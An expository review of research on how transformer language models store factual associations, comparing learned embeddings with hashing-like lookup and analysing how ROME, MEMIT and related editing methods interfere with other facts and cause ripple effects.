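The capacity theorems for random keys assume that a subject's vector contains no information about the subject, so the MLP or attention weights have to store every fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training can also change the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Its invented world has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace or occupation. Each relation pairs the subjects with answers at random, and all the relations use the same pool of answers.

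They first prove that a very small MLP is enough. In their construction, each subject's embedding has a block for each relation that contains a code for the answer. A physicist born in Warsaw would have "Warsaw" in the birthplace block and "physicist" in the occupation block. To answer a question about the birthplace, the MLP only has to let that block through and suppress the others. ReLU neurons can suppress a block because adding a large negative number to it makes their output zero. The embedding dimension and the number of neurons are both proportional to $R\log N$, so multiplying the number of subjects by 1,000 adds only a fixed amount for each relation.

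The facts still take up space, but now in the embedding table, which has a separate row for each subject. Subjects therefore don't need to share storage with each other, though all the answers about one subject share a single vector. This is more like an ordinary table with one record per subject than a hashing sketch.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution, using one-layer transformers trained on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. They also trained versions with the subject embeddings frozen at random values, which enforces the random-key assumption. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the embeddings were trained, compared with 512 when they were frozen.

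The dimension needed also grew differently in the two kinds of network, in tests with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, it grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly with the square root of that number if the width grew along with the dimension. The frozen-embedding results match the theorems for random keys, in which capacity grows with the product of neurons and dimensions.

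Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the answers in the learned embeddings. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from embeddings to answers on some subjects, and it predicted the answers for the others almost perfectly. With frozen embeddings, the map did no better than chance. They also altered an embedding to change the answer for one relation. The network then usually gave the new answer, and its answers for the subject's other relations mostly stayed the same. This is a targeted edit with few side effects, made in the embedding instead of the MLP.

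In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues changed all the facts at once. They kept the trained MLP, invented a new set of random facts and calculated embeddings that contained the new answers. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the old facts in its own weights couldn't have done this, so it must have learned a general way of selecting answers.

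Networks that were too small made revealing mistakes. The table compares two networks of similar accuracy, both trained on 16 relations, and shows each type of error as a share of all wrong answers.

| | Learned embeddings, 48 dimensions | Random embeddings, 256 dimensions | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 55% | Near zero |
| Right subject, wrong relation | 84% | 39% | 0.37% |
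| Right relation, similar subject | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| Answer with an embedding near the right one | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.24% |

With learned embeddings, most errors were true answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace. Literal hashing would instead return answers that belong to unrelated subjects. Even with random embeddings, 39% of errors were of this kind, probably because two questions about the same subject both contain that subject's vector. If real models behave similarly, an edit may be most likely to damage other facts about the edited subject. CounterFact's specificity test would miss this damage because it only checks other subjects.

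Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed learned maps even in networks with enough weights for a simple lookup table, so lack of space doesn't seem to be why networks form structured embeddings. With the embeddings frozen, the same small networks stored the connections as a lookup. In one wide network, the lookup table formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think lookup is enough to explain how networks store unconnected facts. But Ravfogel and colleagues found structure even with random facts, so storing several answers for one subject may be enough to produce it.

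### Moving an entity on a ring

Editing such a structure can do much more damage than editing a lookup table. Nishi and colleagues could measure this because they had designed the structure themselves. They arranged all 2,048 entities in three rings, each in an independent random order. In each ring, eight relations linked each entity to those one to four steps away in either direction, for 49,152 facts in all. The training text consisted of walks along these links, alternating entities with the relations that connected them.

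The network had two layers and 24 dimensions, or roughly 64,000 parameters. Specifying one of 2,048 entities takes 11 bits, so storing every fact separately would take about 540,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could hold only about 230,000 bits. Storing the order of the three rings would take only about 59,000. The network must have used the ring structure, because it recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each ring. It did equally well on facts that Nishi and colleagues had left out of training but that followed from others. Projections of its internal vectors also showed rings.

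They then edited one fact at a time with ROME and three later methods. Each edit replaced the right answer with an entity one to four steps away from it on the same ring. The methods could use a second ring to determine what to preserve, but they did not edit or otherwise use the third. The table shows the network's average loss of accuracy on the third ring, in percentage points.

| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
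|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

To measure the damage inside the network, Nishi and colleagues calculated the distance between the vectors of every pair of entities before and after the edit. If $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ are the tables of these distances, the distortion is

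$$R(D_*)=\frac{\lVert D_*-D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They call a large distortion "representation shattering". With ROME, the distortion of the third ring was 12 times as large for edits of two steps as for edits of one, and 16 times as large for four steps. With MEMIT and PMET, it grew three- to fourfold between one step and two but then changed little, although accuracy kept falling. Distortion therefore doesn't account for all the damage.

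Even when Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the network had learned wrongly, accuracy on the third ring fell by an average of 22 points, compared with 2 points for PMET. Across these corrections, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

Random collisions can't explain why an edit does more damage when the new value is farther from the old one. In a hash table, overwriting a value affects the same few items whatever the new value is. The damage looks much more like distortion of a learned map, which a short move stretches slightly and a longer one tears.

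But ROME's two-step edits lowered accuracy by about 67 points on all three rings, although an entity's neighbours on one ring are scattered at random on the others. A tear, by contrast, should do the most damage near the edited entity, on the edited ring. Nishi and colleagues themselves cite shared parameters as a reason unrelated facts suffer.

A linear memory with a learned map of values would explain both results. Moving an answer further along a ring takes a larger change to the weights, and part of that change reaches facts on all three rings if their keys overlap with the edited one. With the usual four neurons per dimension, the MLP would have 96 neurons, and even random keys would overlap by about 1/10, compared with 1/80 in GPT-2 XL. With 2,048 entities in 24 dimensions, the decoding margins are probably small as well. A one-step edit could then stay within most margins while a two-step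 edit exceeds them, which would account for the sudden jump in the table. If this explanation is right, distance along the ring should stop mattering when the edits are repeated with frozen random embeddings.

### From small worlds to large models

Real models have to discard most of the detail in their training text. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of that text. Experiments in which every fact appears equally often can't show which details real models keep.

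Allen-Zhu and Li made their invented data slightly more realistic by adding junk biographies that hardly ever repeated. When these made up seven-eighths of the training text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each one 100 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Two bits per parameter therefore better describes what a model can store under good conditions than what a particular model has stored.

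Another difference is that each of Ravfogel and colleagues' invented subjects is a single token with its own embedding, whereas "Space Needle" consists of several tokens that also occur in other names. A real model would have to assemble the subject's record in its early layers. They found signs of this in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, using linear probes trained to predict the answer from the vector at the last token of the subject's name. The probes worked best between about half and four-fifths of the way through the network. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the subject's vector contains the answers, but not that the models use them in the same way as the small networks.

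Nishi and colleagues also looked for shattering in pretrained models. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters represents the months of the year as a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about which month comes a given number of months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring distorted and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. In GPT-2 XL, they changed the country of each of 25 European cities to either the nearest wrong country on the model's internal map or the farthest. Changes to the farthest country caused, on average, only 1.15 times as much distortion as changes to the nearest. Distance therefore still has an effect in this larger network, but a far weaker one than on the invented rings.

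## Overlap between stored facts in pretrained models

Researchers can run a pretrained language model on a name and record the key that an MLP layer computes for it, even without a list of the facts the model stores. For edits made with ROME, these keys are enough to calculate how much of a change to one fact carries over to another.

### How an edit to one fact reaches another

ROME adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}$ to the layer's output matrix $W$, where $k_e$ is the key of the edited fact. Let $\delta_e=v_e-Wk_e$ be the change that the editor wants in that fact's value. ROME sets $\Lambda$ to $\delta_e$ divided by the number $k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e$, so that the edited key receives exactly $\delta_e$. Multiplying the added term by the key $k_j$ of another fact gives the shift in that fact's value:

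$$\text{shift of fact } j = p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta_e,\qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}.$$

The number $p$ is the share of the edit that fact $j$ receives. Fact $j$ receives the whole change when $p=1$ and none of it when $p=0$. When $p$ is negative, the fact's value moves in the opposite direction.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this formula and extended it to a series of edits, where the shifts add up. Later edits also shift facts that ROME has already edited, so the first edited fact receives a share of every later change, and only the most recent one holds exactly the value the editor chose.

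The matrix $C$ is the sum of each key's outer product with itself over a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions are common among keys. Multiplying by its inverse discounts those directions. Suppose keys have only two entries, and the first is usually about ten times as large as the second, so $C$ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The keys $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98, but they agree only in the first entry, which is large for every key. Dividing each entry by its usual size, a rescaling statisticians call whitening, gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles, so $p$ is 0.

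Hu and colleagues found that in the last layers of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone, so $p$ is 1 for two facts about the same subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) suggests that this is why a second edit to a subject can damage the first. A $p$ of 1 does not reduce the edit's effect on the subject's other facts, so they survive only if $\delta_e$ itself does not alter them.

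### Measurements in eleven models

Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ in every layer of eleven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They chose 128 CounterFact facts at random from those that all the models completed correctly, recorded the key at the last token of each subject, and compared every key with every other.

In all the models and layers, the values of $p$ peaked sharply at zero with long tails, meaning that most pairs of facts hardly overlapped but a few overlapped strongly. In the first layer, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had values between 0.87 and 1.00 in the four models whose top pairs Hu and colleagues listed. In GPT-2 small, $p$ was 0.98 for an edit to Mayakovsky and 0.87 for an edit to Bukovsky, because $p$ is relative to the edited key's length after whitening. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing the first layer to make French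 Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

They describe such pairs as closely related knowledge, since both men were native speakers of Russian. But the list of top pairs suggests a simpler explanation. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, seven pairs had a $p$ of 1.00 in both directions:

| First subject | Second subject |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | University of Washington |
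| Croatia | Independent State of Croatia |
| Afghanistan | Kingdom of Afghanistan |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | Vladimir Bukovsky |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov | Nikolay Nekrasov |
| Pierre Trabaud | Patrick Rambaud |
| Windows 8.1 | Mac OS X 10.1 |

The first pair is one subject that occurs in two facts. In every other pair, the names end in the same letters or digits. The last token of a name is often only a fragment, such as "rome" in "Chrome", an example from *SUIT* (2025). In GPT-J, attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key in that layer, whatever they refer to. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP and mixes in some information from earlier tokens, which would explain why most of these pairs score slightly below 1.

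The next pairs on GPT-J's list support this reading. Windows 2000 overlaps with the Honda S2000, a car, and the Honda CBX, a motorcycle, overlaps with the video game Final Fantasy X. The two items in each pair have little in common except their names' endings, although the overlaps are only 0.10 to 0.13.

In the first layer, the strongest overlaps work like a hash function that uses only the end of the name. They are real collisions, but neither random nor based on meaning. We can infer little from them about ordinary edits to GPT-J, because ROME edits the sixth layer by default, and by then attention has combined the parts of the name. Hu and colleagues also found strong overlaps in later layers, but listed individual pairs only for the first.

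### How much overlap is unavoidable

To judge whether an overlap is large, one needs to know what level to expect. A short calculation, which does not come from Hu and colleagues, gives a baseline. Let $K$ be the matrix whose columns are the $n$ keys used to compute $C$, each with $D$ entries, so that $C=KK^{\top}$. The table of all whitened products is then

$$G=K^{\top}C^{-1}K,$$

and $p(k_i,k_j)=G_{ij}/G_{ii}$. Multiplying $G$ by itself gives $K^{\top}C^{-1}(KK^{\top})C^{-1}K$, which is $G$ again. A symmetric matrix with this property is a projection. Reading off the $i$-th diagonal entry of $G^2=G$ gives $\sum_j G_{ij}^2=G_{ii}$, and dividing by $G_{ii}^2$ gives

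$$\sum_{j\neq i}p(k_i,k_j)^2=\frac{1}{G_{ii}}-1.$$

The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, here $D$, so their average is $D/n$. For a key whose diagonal entry equals this average, the squared overlaps with the other $n-1$ keys add up to $n/D-1$. Their mean is close to $1/D$ when $n$ is much larger than $D$, so the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt D$. GPT-J has $D = 16{,}384$ neurons in each MLP layer, which gives a typical overlap of about 1/128, or 0.8%.

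The calculation requires only enough varied keys for $C$ to have an inverse, and an average taken over the same keys used to compute $C$. The keys needn't be random, so the average overlap would be the same whether a model arranged them perfectly or scattered them by hashing. If there were no more keys than neurons and no key was a linear combination of the others, $G$ would be the identity matrix and no two keys would overlap. With more keys than neurons, training can change which keys overlap but not the average overlap.

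The baseline could differ for a particular edit. A key that points in an unusual direction has a larger $G_{ii}$ and therefore a smaller average overlap. The $n$ keys also come from all the words and punctuation in the sample, including "the" and commas, so the average overlap among names of people and places could be higher.

At this background level, a single edit to GPT-J should rarely alter another answer. After 100 edits of similar size, the shifts add up to about 8% if their directions are independent and 78% if they all point the same way.

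Real edits may fall between these figures. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) argues that the requests in a batch often share concepts and sentence patterns, which makes their internal representations interfere. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) examined successive edits to models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed many different weights, but later ones kept changing the same small group, mostly in the same direction. If ROME's edits to a text-only model follow the same pattern, the 8% estimate is too low.

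### Larger models and heavier tails

The average squared overlap is nearly fixed, so any difference between models must be in the tails of the distribution. For each model, the table compares the typical background overlap with the 20th-largest of the 16,256 first-layer values of $p$ that Hu and colleagues calculated.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Background overlap | 20th-largest $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
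| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 1.8% | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 5,120 | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.8% | 0.07 |

The three GPT-2 models have the same design, and as they grow, the 20th-largest value falls much faster than the background. This suggests that the larger ones keep more names apart in this layer. The drop to 0.07 in GPT-J is harder to interpret because its first MLP works differently, but its largest overlaps are still higher than random keys would produce. The largest overlap among 128 random keys of that length would be about 3%, while GPT-J reaches 13% even without the seven identical pairs.

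Hu and colleagues measured the trend using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values stand out. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which they took to mean that larger models store facts with less superposition. It was lower in later layers than in earlier ones, and lower in Llama 2 than in smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

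Kurtosis is a poor measure here because it can rise with model size even if larger models store facts the same way. The University of Washington occurs twice among the 128 facts, which guarantees two values of 1.00 in every model. If all the other keys were random, those two values would give a kurtosis of about 600 in GPT-2 small and 1,200 in GPT-2 large. The larger model has longer keys, which make the other values smaller, so the same two outliers raise the kurtosis more. The falling values in the table are better evidence for the trend, though they cover only the first layer.

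### Is overlap the fundamental reason why edits fail?

Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" why models break down after many edits. They argue that interference disappears if every overlap $p$ is zero and otherwise builds up until the model forgets. The first claim is correct for ROME's update rule, because an edit with no overlap would leave the layer's output for every other key unchanged.

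The second half doesn't follow from the formula, because a nonzero $p$ shifts a value but may not shift it beyond the fact's decoding margin. Hu and colleagues also write that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends towards infinity, which requires the shifts to keep pointing in similar directions.

The damage also depends on the size of $\delta_e$, which the editing method sets. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why a method may need a large one. Using 100 CounterFact examples and a Llama 2 model, the researchers compared the key for each subject with the keys for other versions of that subject, on a whitened scale where the original scores 1. Rephrasing the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered the score to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt lowered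 it to between 0.2 and 0.9. Yet the keys for some different people, such as the basketball players Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped.

If a reworded subject receives only 40% of an edit, the edit must be 2.5 times as large to have its full effect on that wording, which also multiplies the interference with every unrelated fact by 2.5. A good edit therefore needs keys that overlap heavily between different names for one subject and only slightly between different subjects. The model's own keys don't reliably meet either requirement.

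Hu and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly and found that the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it had forgotten them. This confirms that damage from ROME's edits accumulates, but it doesn't show that overlap is the cause, because repeated edits could also do harm by making the weights too large or by using badly chosen values. A stronger test would check whether the model forgets the facts with the highest $p$ first.

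Huang, Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). They grouped edits to GPT-J by the similarity between the edited key and the keys of nearby facts that should have stayed the same. With each of five editing methods, unwanted changes became more common as that similarity increased. The clearest predictor was how densely the facts to be preserved were packed together. Facts that should have changed along with the edited one did so more often when similarity was moderate, but could do so less often when similarity was strong and they needed different new values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, because they didn't change the overlaps themselves. Facts with similar keys may be fragile for some other reason.

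"Superposition" is also a broader claim than the measurements support. The definition Shi and colleagues use also requires a decoder that can tell the stored items apart, and GPT-J's first MLP doesn't meet this condition for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. Their keys there are identical, so the layer returns the same value for both, and only other parts of the model can distinguish them.

### How a model looks up an athlete

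The overlap formula treats a layer as a matrix and ignores how the model produces the keys. Google DeepMind studied that process for athletes' names in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that pure hashing can't explain how the model recalls the athletes' sports. The five MLP layers that did the lookup contained about 50,000 neurons.

Besides hashing, the researchers tested a simpler idea, in which individual neurons recognize whole names in one step. Like the ReLU neuron that queries a Bloom filter, such a neuron would respond only when all parts of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", are present. To save space, each neuron could do this for many athletes at once. All three of this idea's predictions failed.

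Recall became worse when the researchers cut the connections between the five layers, especially those from the first. The later layers therefore use the output of the earlier ones, whereas all five would work in parallel if the neurons recognized names directly.

The second prediction was about how neurons respond to combinations. The researchers took a neuron's response to the full name, added its response when neither part was present, and subtracted its responses to each part alone. The result is zero for a neuron that just adds the parts and positive for one that recognizes the combination. For the neurons that contributed directly to the answer, the neuron's own nonlinear function typically accounted for only about 23% of this effect, and the rest was already in its input.

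The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan stored in the model and replaced each neuron's output in turn with its average. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another, although a neuron that recognizes Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

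ROME gives all nine facts about the athlete the same key, so they overlap completely in its editing formula, but the model seems to rely on different neurons for each. Facts about one subject may be more separate in the model than ROME's formula implies. However, this evidence comes from a single athlete, and the effect of removing one neuron can be misleading if other neurons compensate.

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind argued that there may be little more to find. If a task is pure memorization, no general property of a name helps to predict the answer, so the intermediate steps need not represent anything meaningful. One can still describe each neuron as a lookup table that lists its response to every athlete, and the network's output as the sum of these tables. Training then resembles solving a large set of constraints, in which the sum must favour the right sport for each name. A retrieval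 structure similarly combines several cells into each answer. But the description fits any network with a finite list of inputs, so it doesn't show that the model works like a retrieval structure in any deeper sense.

### Answers as sums of weak contributions

Other parts of the model combine unreliable readings much as a sketch does. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how the same Pythia model completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the score of each possible answer at the end of the prompt.

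They found four kinds of contribution. Some attention heads read from the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others read from the words "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of a range of countries, without favouring the correct one. Many of these contributions would give a wrong answer on their own, but all four kinds raise Italy's score, so it ends up highest.

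The attention heads that read from the subject often supply irrelevant facts. Given a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". So even an unedited model raises the scores of some wrong answers related to the subject, and it outputs the correct answer because that answer's total score is highest. Editing an MLP layer in the middle of the model changes what these heads read, but the contribution from the question's wording stays roughly the same.

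A count-min sketch also combines several imperfect readings, but it relies on each row making different, random mistakes. The heads here make systematic mistakes. One group confuses facts about the same subject, and the other confuses answers of the same type. Only the right answer fits both the subject and the answer type, so this arrangement needs no hashing. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, limited to those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms when they looked briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia.

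### Attention heads that resemble Bloom filters

An attention head in GPT-2 small checks the prompt for repeated words, and its errors follow the Bloom-filter formula, which makes it the most literal match between part of a language model and a sketch. Balogh tested it with fixed-length prompts containing 5 to 180 different words, followed by new words. The head wrongly treated 63% of the new words as repeats when the prompt contained 5 different words, 97% when it contained 20, and all of them when it contained 50 or more.

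The match is weaker evidence for a shared memory than it looks. The best fit used 0.86 hash functions, close to one. With a single hash function, the Bloom-filter formula becomes $1-e^{-n/m}$, which is also the chance of at least one false match in $n$ independent comparisons. If the head had an 18% chance of mistaking a new word for each earlier word, it would make an error 63% of the time with 5 earlier words and 98% of the time with 20. Attention compares each word with the earlier ones separately, so the curve can arise even if no words share storage.

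Two other heads that detect repeated words don't follow the formula. They mistook at most 4% of new words for repeats, even with 180 different words in the prompt. A Bloom filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension of the head, would mistake more than 94% of new words for repeats. A fourth head seemed to fit the formula well until Balogh kept the prompt length constant, which showed that the head responded to all earlier text.

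Errors are also more common when the words are similar. The head that fits the curve misclassified 85% of new words as repeats when their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the earlier word's, but only about 1% at 0.4. Balogh compares this to locality-sensitive hashing.

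## What a single edit disturbs in a pretrained model

If an edit gives the United States a new president, the model should also name a new first lady. This is a ripple effect, because it follows from the edited fact. The currency should still be the dollar, and a change to it would be a side effect.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the set of facts that have to change to match it. If an edit moved Rome from Italy to France, for example, the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome would also have to change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead uses the term for the unwanted changes that editing methods try to eliminate.

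Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of change in GPT-J with five editing methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. This error rate was highest for AlphaEdit, at 71.2%, although it is designed to protect other facts. The facts to be preserved were all closely related to the edited one, such as an athlete's nationality when the edit changed their team, so these rates don't apply to the model's knowledge as a whole.

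The facts that an edit damages can help identify the cause of the damage. Damage to unrelated facts would fit random collisions, while damage to facts about similar subjects would fit a learned map or a similarity-preserving hash. If other facts about the edited subject are damaged most, the likely cause is the key that the editing method uses. If nearly everything gets worse, the change to the weights was probably too large.

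### Other facts about the same subject

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* introduces a benchmark for measuring what happens when ROME and MEMIT use the same key for every fact about a subject. The benchmark has 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. The researchers made sets of edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a Llama 2 model, where the edits in a set were either all about one subject or each about a different subject.

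ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Three methods that don't compute a key from the subject were hardly affected, although they were less effective in general. In another test, the first edit in a series held up much less well when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. The same was true of the first edit when GPT-J was given just two MEMIT edits.

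When the researchers made the same number of MEMIT edits to GPT-J but gave each subject three edits instead of one, efficacy and generalization fell, but CounterFact's specificity score stayed the same. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, didn't change either.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested how editing one fact about a subject affects other facts about it. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should have said that he speaks Arabic, but it tended to answer "Syria" instead. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". An edit seems to make the new answer more likely whatever the question is.

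Facts about one subject therefore collide, but the editing method may cause the collisions, because Pythia seemed to use different neurons for different facts about Michael Jordan.

### Similar subjects

Editing methods do fairly well on specificity tests that use subjects similar to the edited one, such as the neighbours in CounterFact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that ROME preserved 85% of the answers that should have stayed the same in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

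However, these tests check only a fixed list of questions. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) gives the example of an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London. The edited model might also say "London" in an unrelated context, or become more likely to mention Big Ben when the text is about the Louvre, and neither error would lower the specificity score.

In 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and others published CounterFact+, a harder version of the benchmark that puts the edited statement before the question about a neighbour. A prompt might first state that the Louvre is in London and then ask which city Notre-Dame is in. They also introduced a score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, which captures any shift in probability, including one towards a city other than Paris or London. A false statement in the prompt might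 also sway an unedited model, so a fair test has to compare the edited and unedited models on the same text.

An edited model can fail this harder test even if the two landmarks' keys don't overlap. The prompt contains the edited subject's name, so the edited layer returns the full new value at that name, and attention can carry that value to the end of the prompt. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Pinzheng Wang and others blamed excessive attention to the edited subject for damage to unrelated knowledge. The original CounterFact test mainly measures how much of an edit leaks from one key to another. CounterFact+ also measures how strongly the edited subject affects the rest of the text, which reveals little about how the model stores facts.

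### Distant facts

To find damage further from the edited fact, researchers need a map of how facts are connected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built one from 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, linking two facts if they share an entity. They trained four models, with 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, to give false answers to selected questions. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, counting only facts the model had answered correctly before this training.

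In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the correct answers one link away from the edited fact became wrong. The share was 80% at two links and 75% at five, so most of the damage didn't depend on how close a fact was to the edited one. Across all four models, about 36% of nearly 139,000 correct answers became wrong.

These figures are probably not a good guide to ROME. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on 150 questions and answers about each false fact and 500 about other things, whereas ROME makes a single calculated change to one matrix. Some of their runs may also have changed several facts at once.

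The damage was widespread but not random. In all four models, a fact was more likely to be lost if many other facts had the same answer. Editing a fact with such a common answer also tended to do more damage elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. A hash function that ignores meaning would produce neither pattern.

A linear memory could explain why edits to popular facts do more damage. Replacing an answer subtracts its value vector from the layer's output for the edited key, and part of that vector from the output for every overlapping key. This lowers the old answer's score for the overlapping facts, which harms only those that share that answer. More facts share a popular answer, so replacing it harms more of them. But this doesn't explain why edits to rare facts also did more damage to popular ones.

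Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share representations or retrieval routes with many other facts. In the three models where they checked this, changing a popular fact altered attention to directly linked entities more than changing a rare one did. The results for more distant entities were less consistent.

Name similarity explains little of the damage. When two names were at least 80% alike, 64% of the correct answers were lost, compared with about 35% when the names were mostly different. But pairs this similar made up less than 1% of all pairs, and the correlation between name similarity and damage across all pairs was 0.05. Collisions like those between names with the same ending in GPT-J's first layer may therefore also occur in other models, but they are rare.

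A single ROME edit can also damage a model's general ability to predict text. Holmov and colleagues found that single edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Some edits cause complete collapse, as when Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica and perplexity rose 50-fold.

A flaw in ROME's implementation caused that collapse. The update formula includes a divisor that can be far outside its normal range when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. In the China example, both the divisor and the size of the weight change were off by a factor of about 1,000. Similar edits to Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, and to Germany in the middle of a prompt did no such harm. A corrected version, r-ROME, avoids the problem, so these collapses are not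 evidence about how models store facts.

### Predicting which facts will change

If shared storage causes side effects, a measure of sharing should predict them. Qin and colleagues used gradients, which show how each weight affects the probability of an answer. Suppose $P_x$ and $P_y$ are the probabilities that a model gives to the answers for facts $x$ and $y$. A small training step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of $P_x$ changes $P_y$ by about

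$$\varepsilon\,\nabla P_x\cdot\nabla P_y.$$

Qin and colleagues' measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how this relates to overlapping keys. For the output matrix of one MLP layer at one token, the gradient for fact $x$ is the outer product $g_xk_x^{\top}$. Here $k_x$ is the fact's key, and $g_x$ is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to make the answer more likely. It follows that

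$$\nabla P_x\cdot\nabla P_y=(g_x\cdot g_y)(k_x\cdot k_y).$$

Two facts affect each other only if their keys overlap and their answers depend on similar directions in the output. Crosstalk in a linear memory is likewise the product of key overlap and value overlap.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, then checked facts that should have changed along with the edited one. GradSim correlated strongly with success, with a correlation of up to 0.85. But the results fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one.

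GradSim is also consistent with edits failing to carry over between languages. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly at right angles, and an edit in one language rarely changed the answer in the other.

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. GradSim therefore predicts ripple effects better than side effects, possibly because it uses the gradient of the original answer, whereas ROME makes a large change towards a new one.

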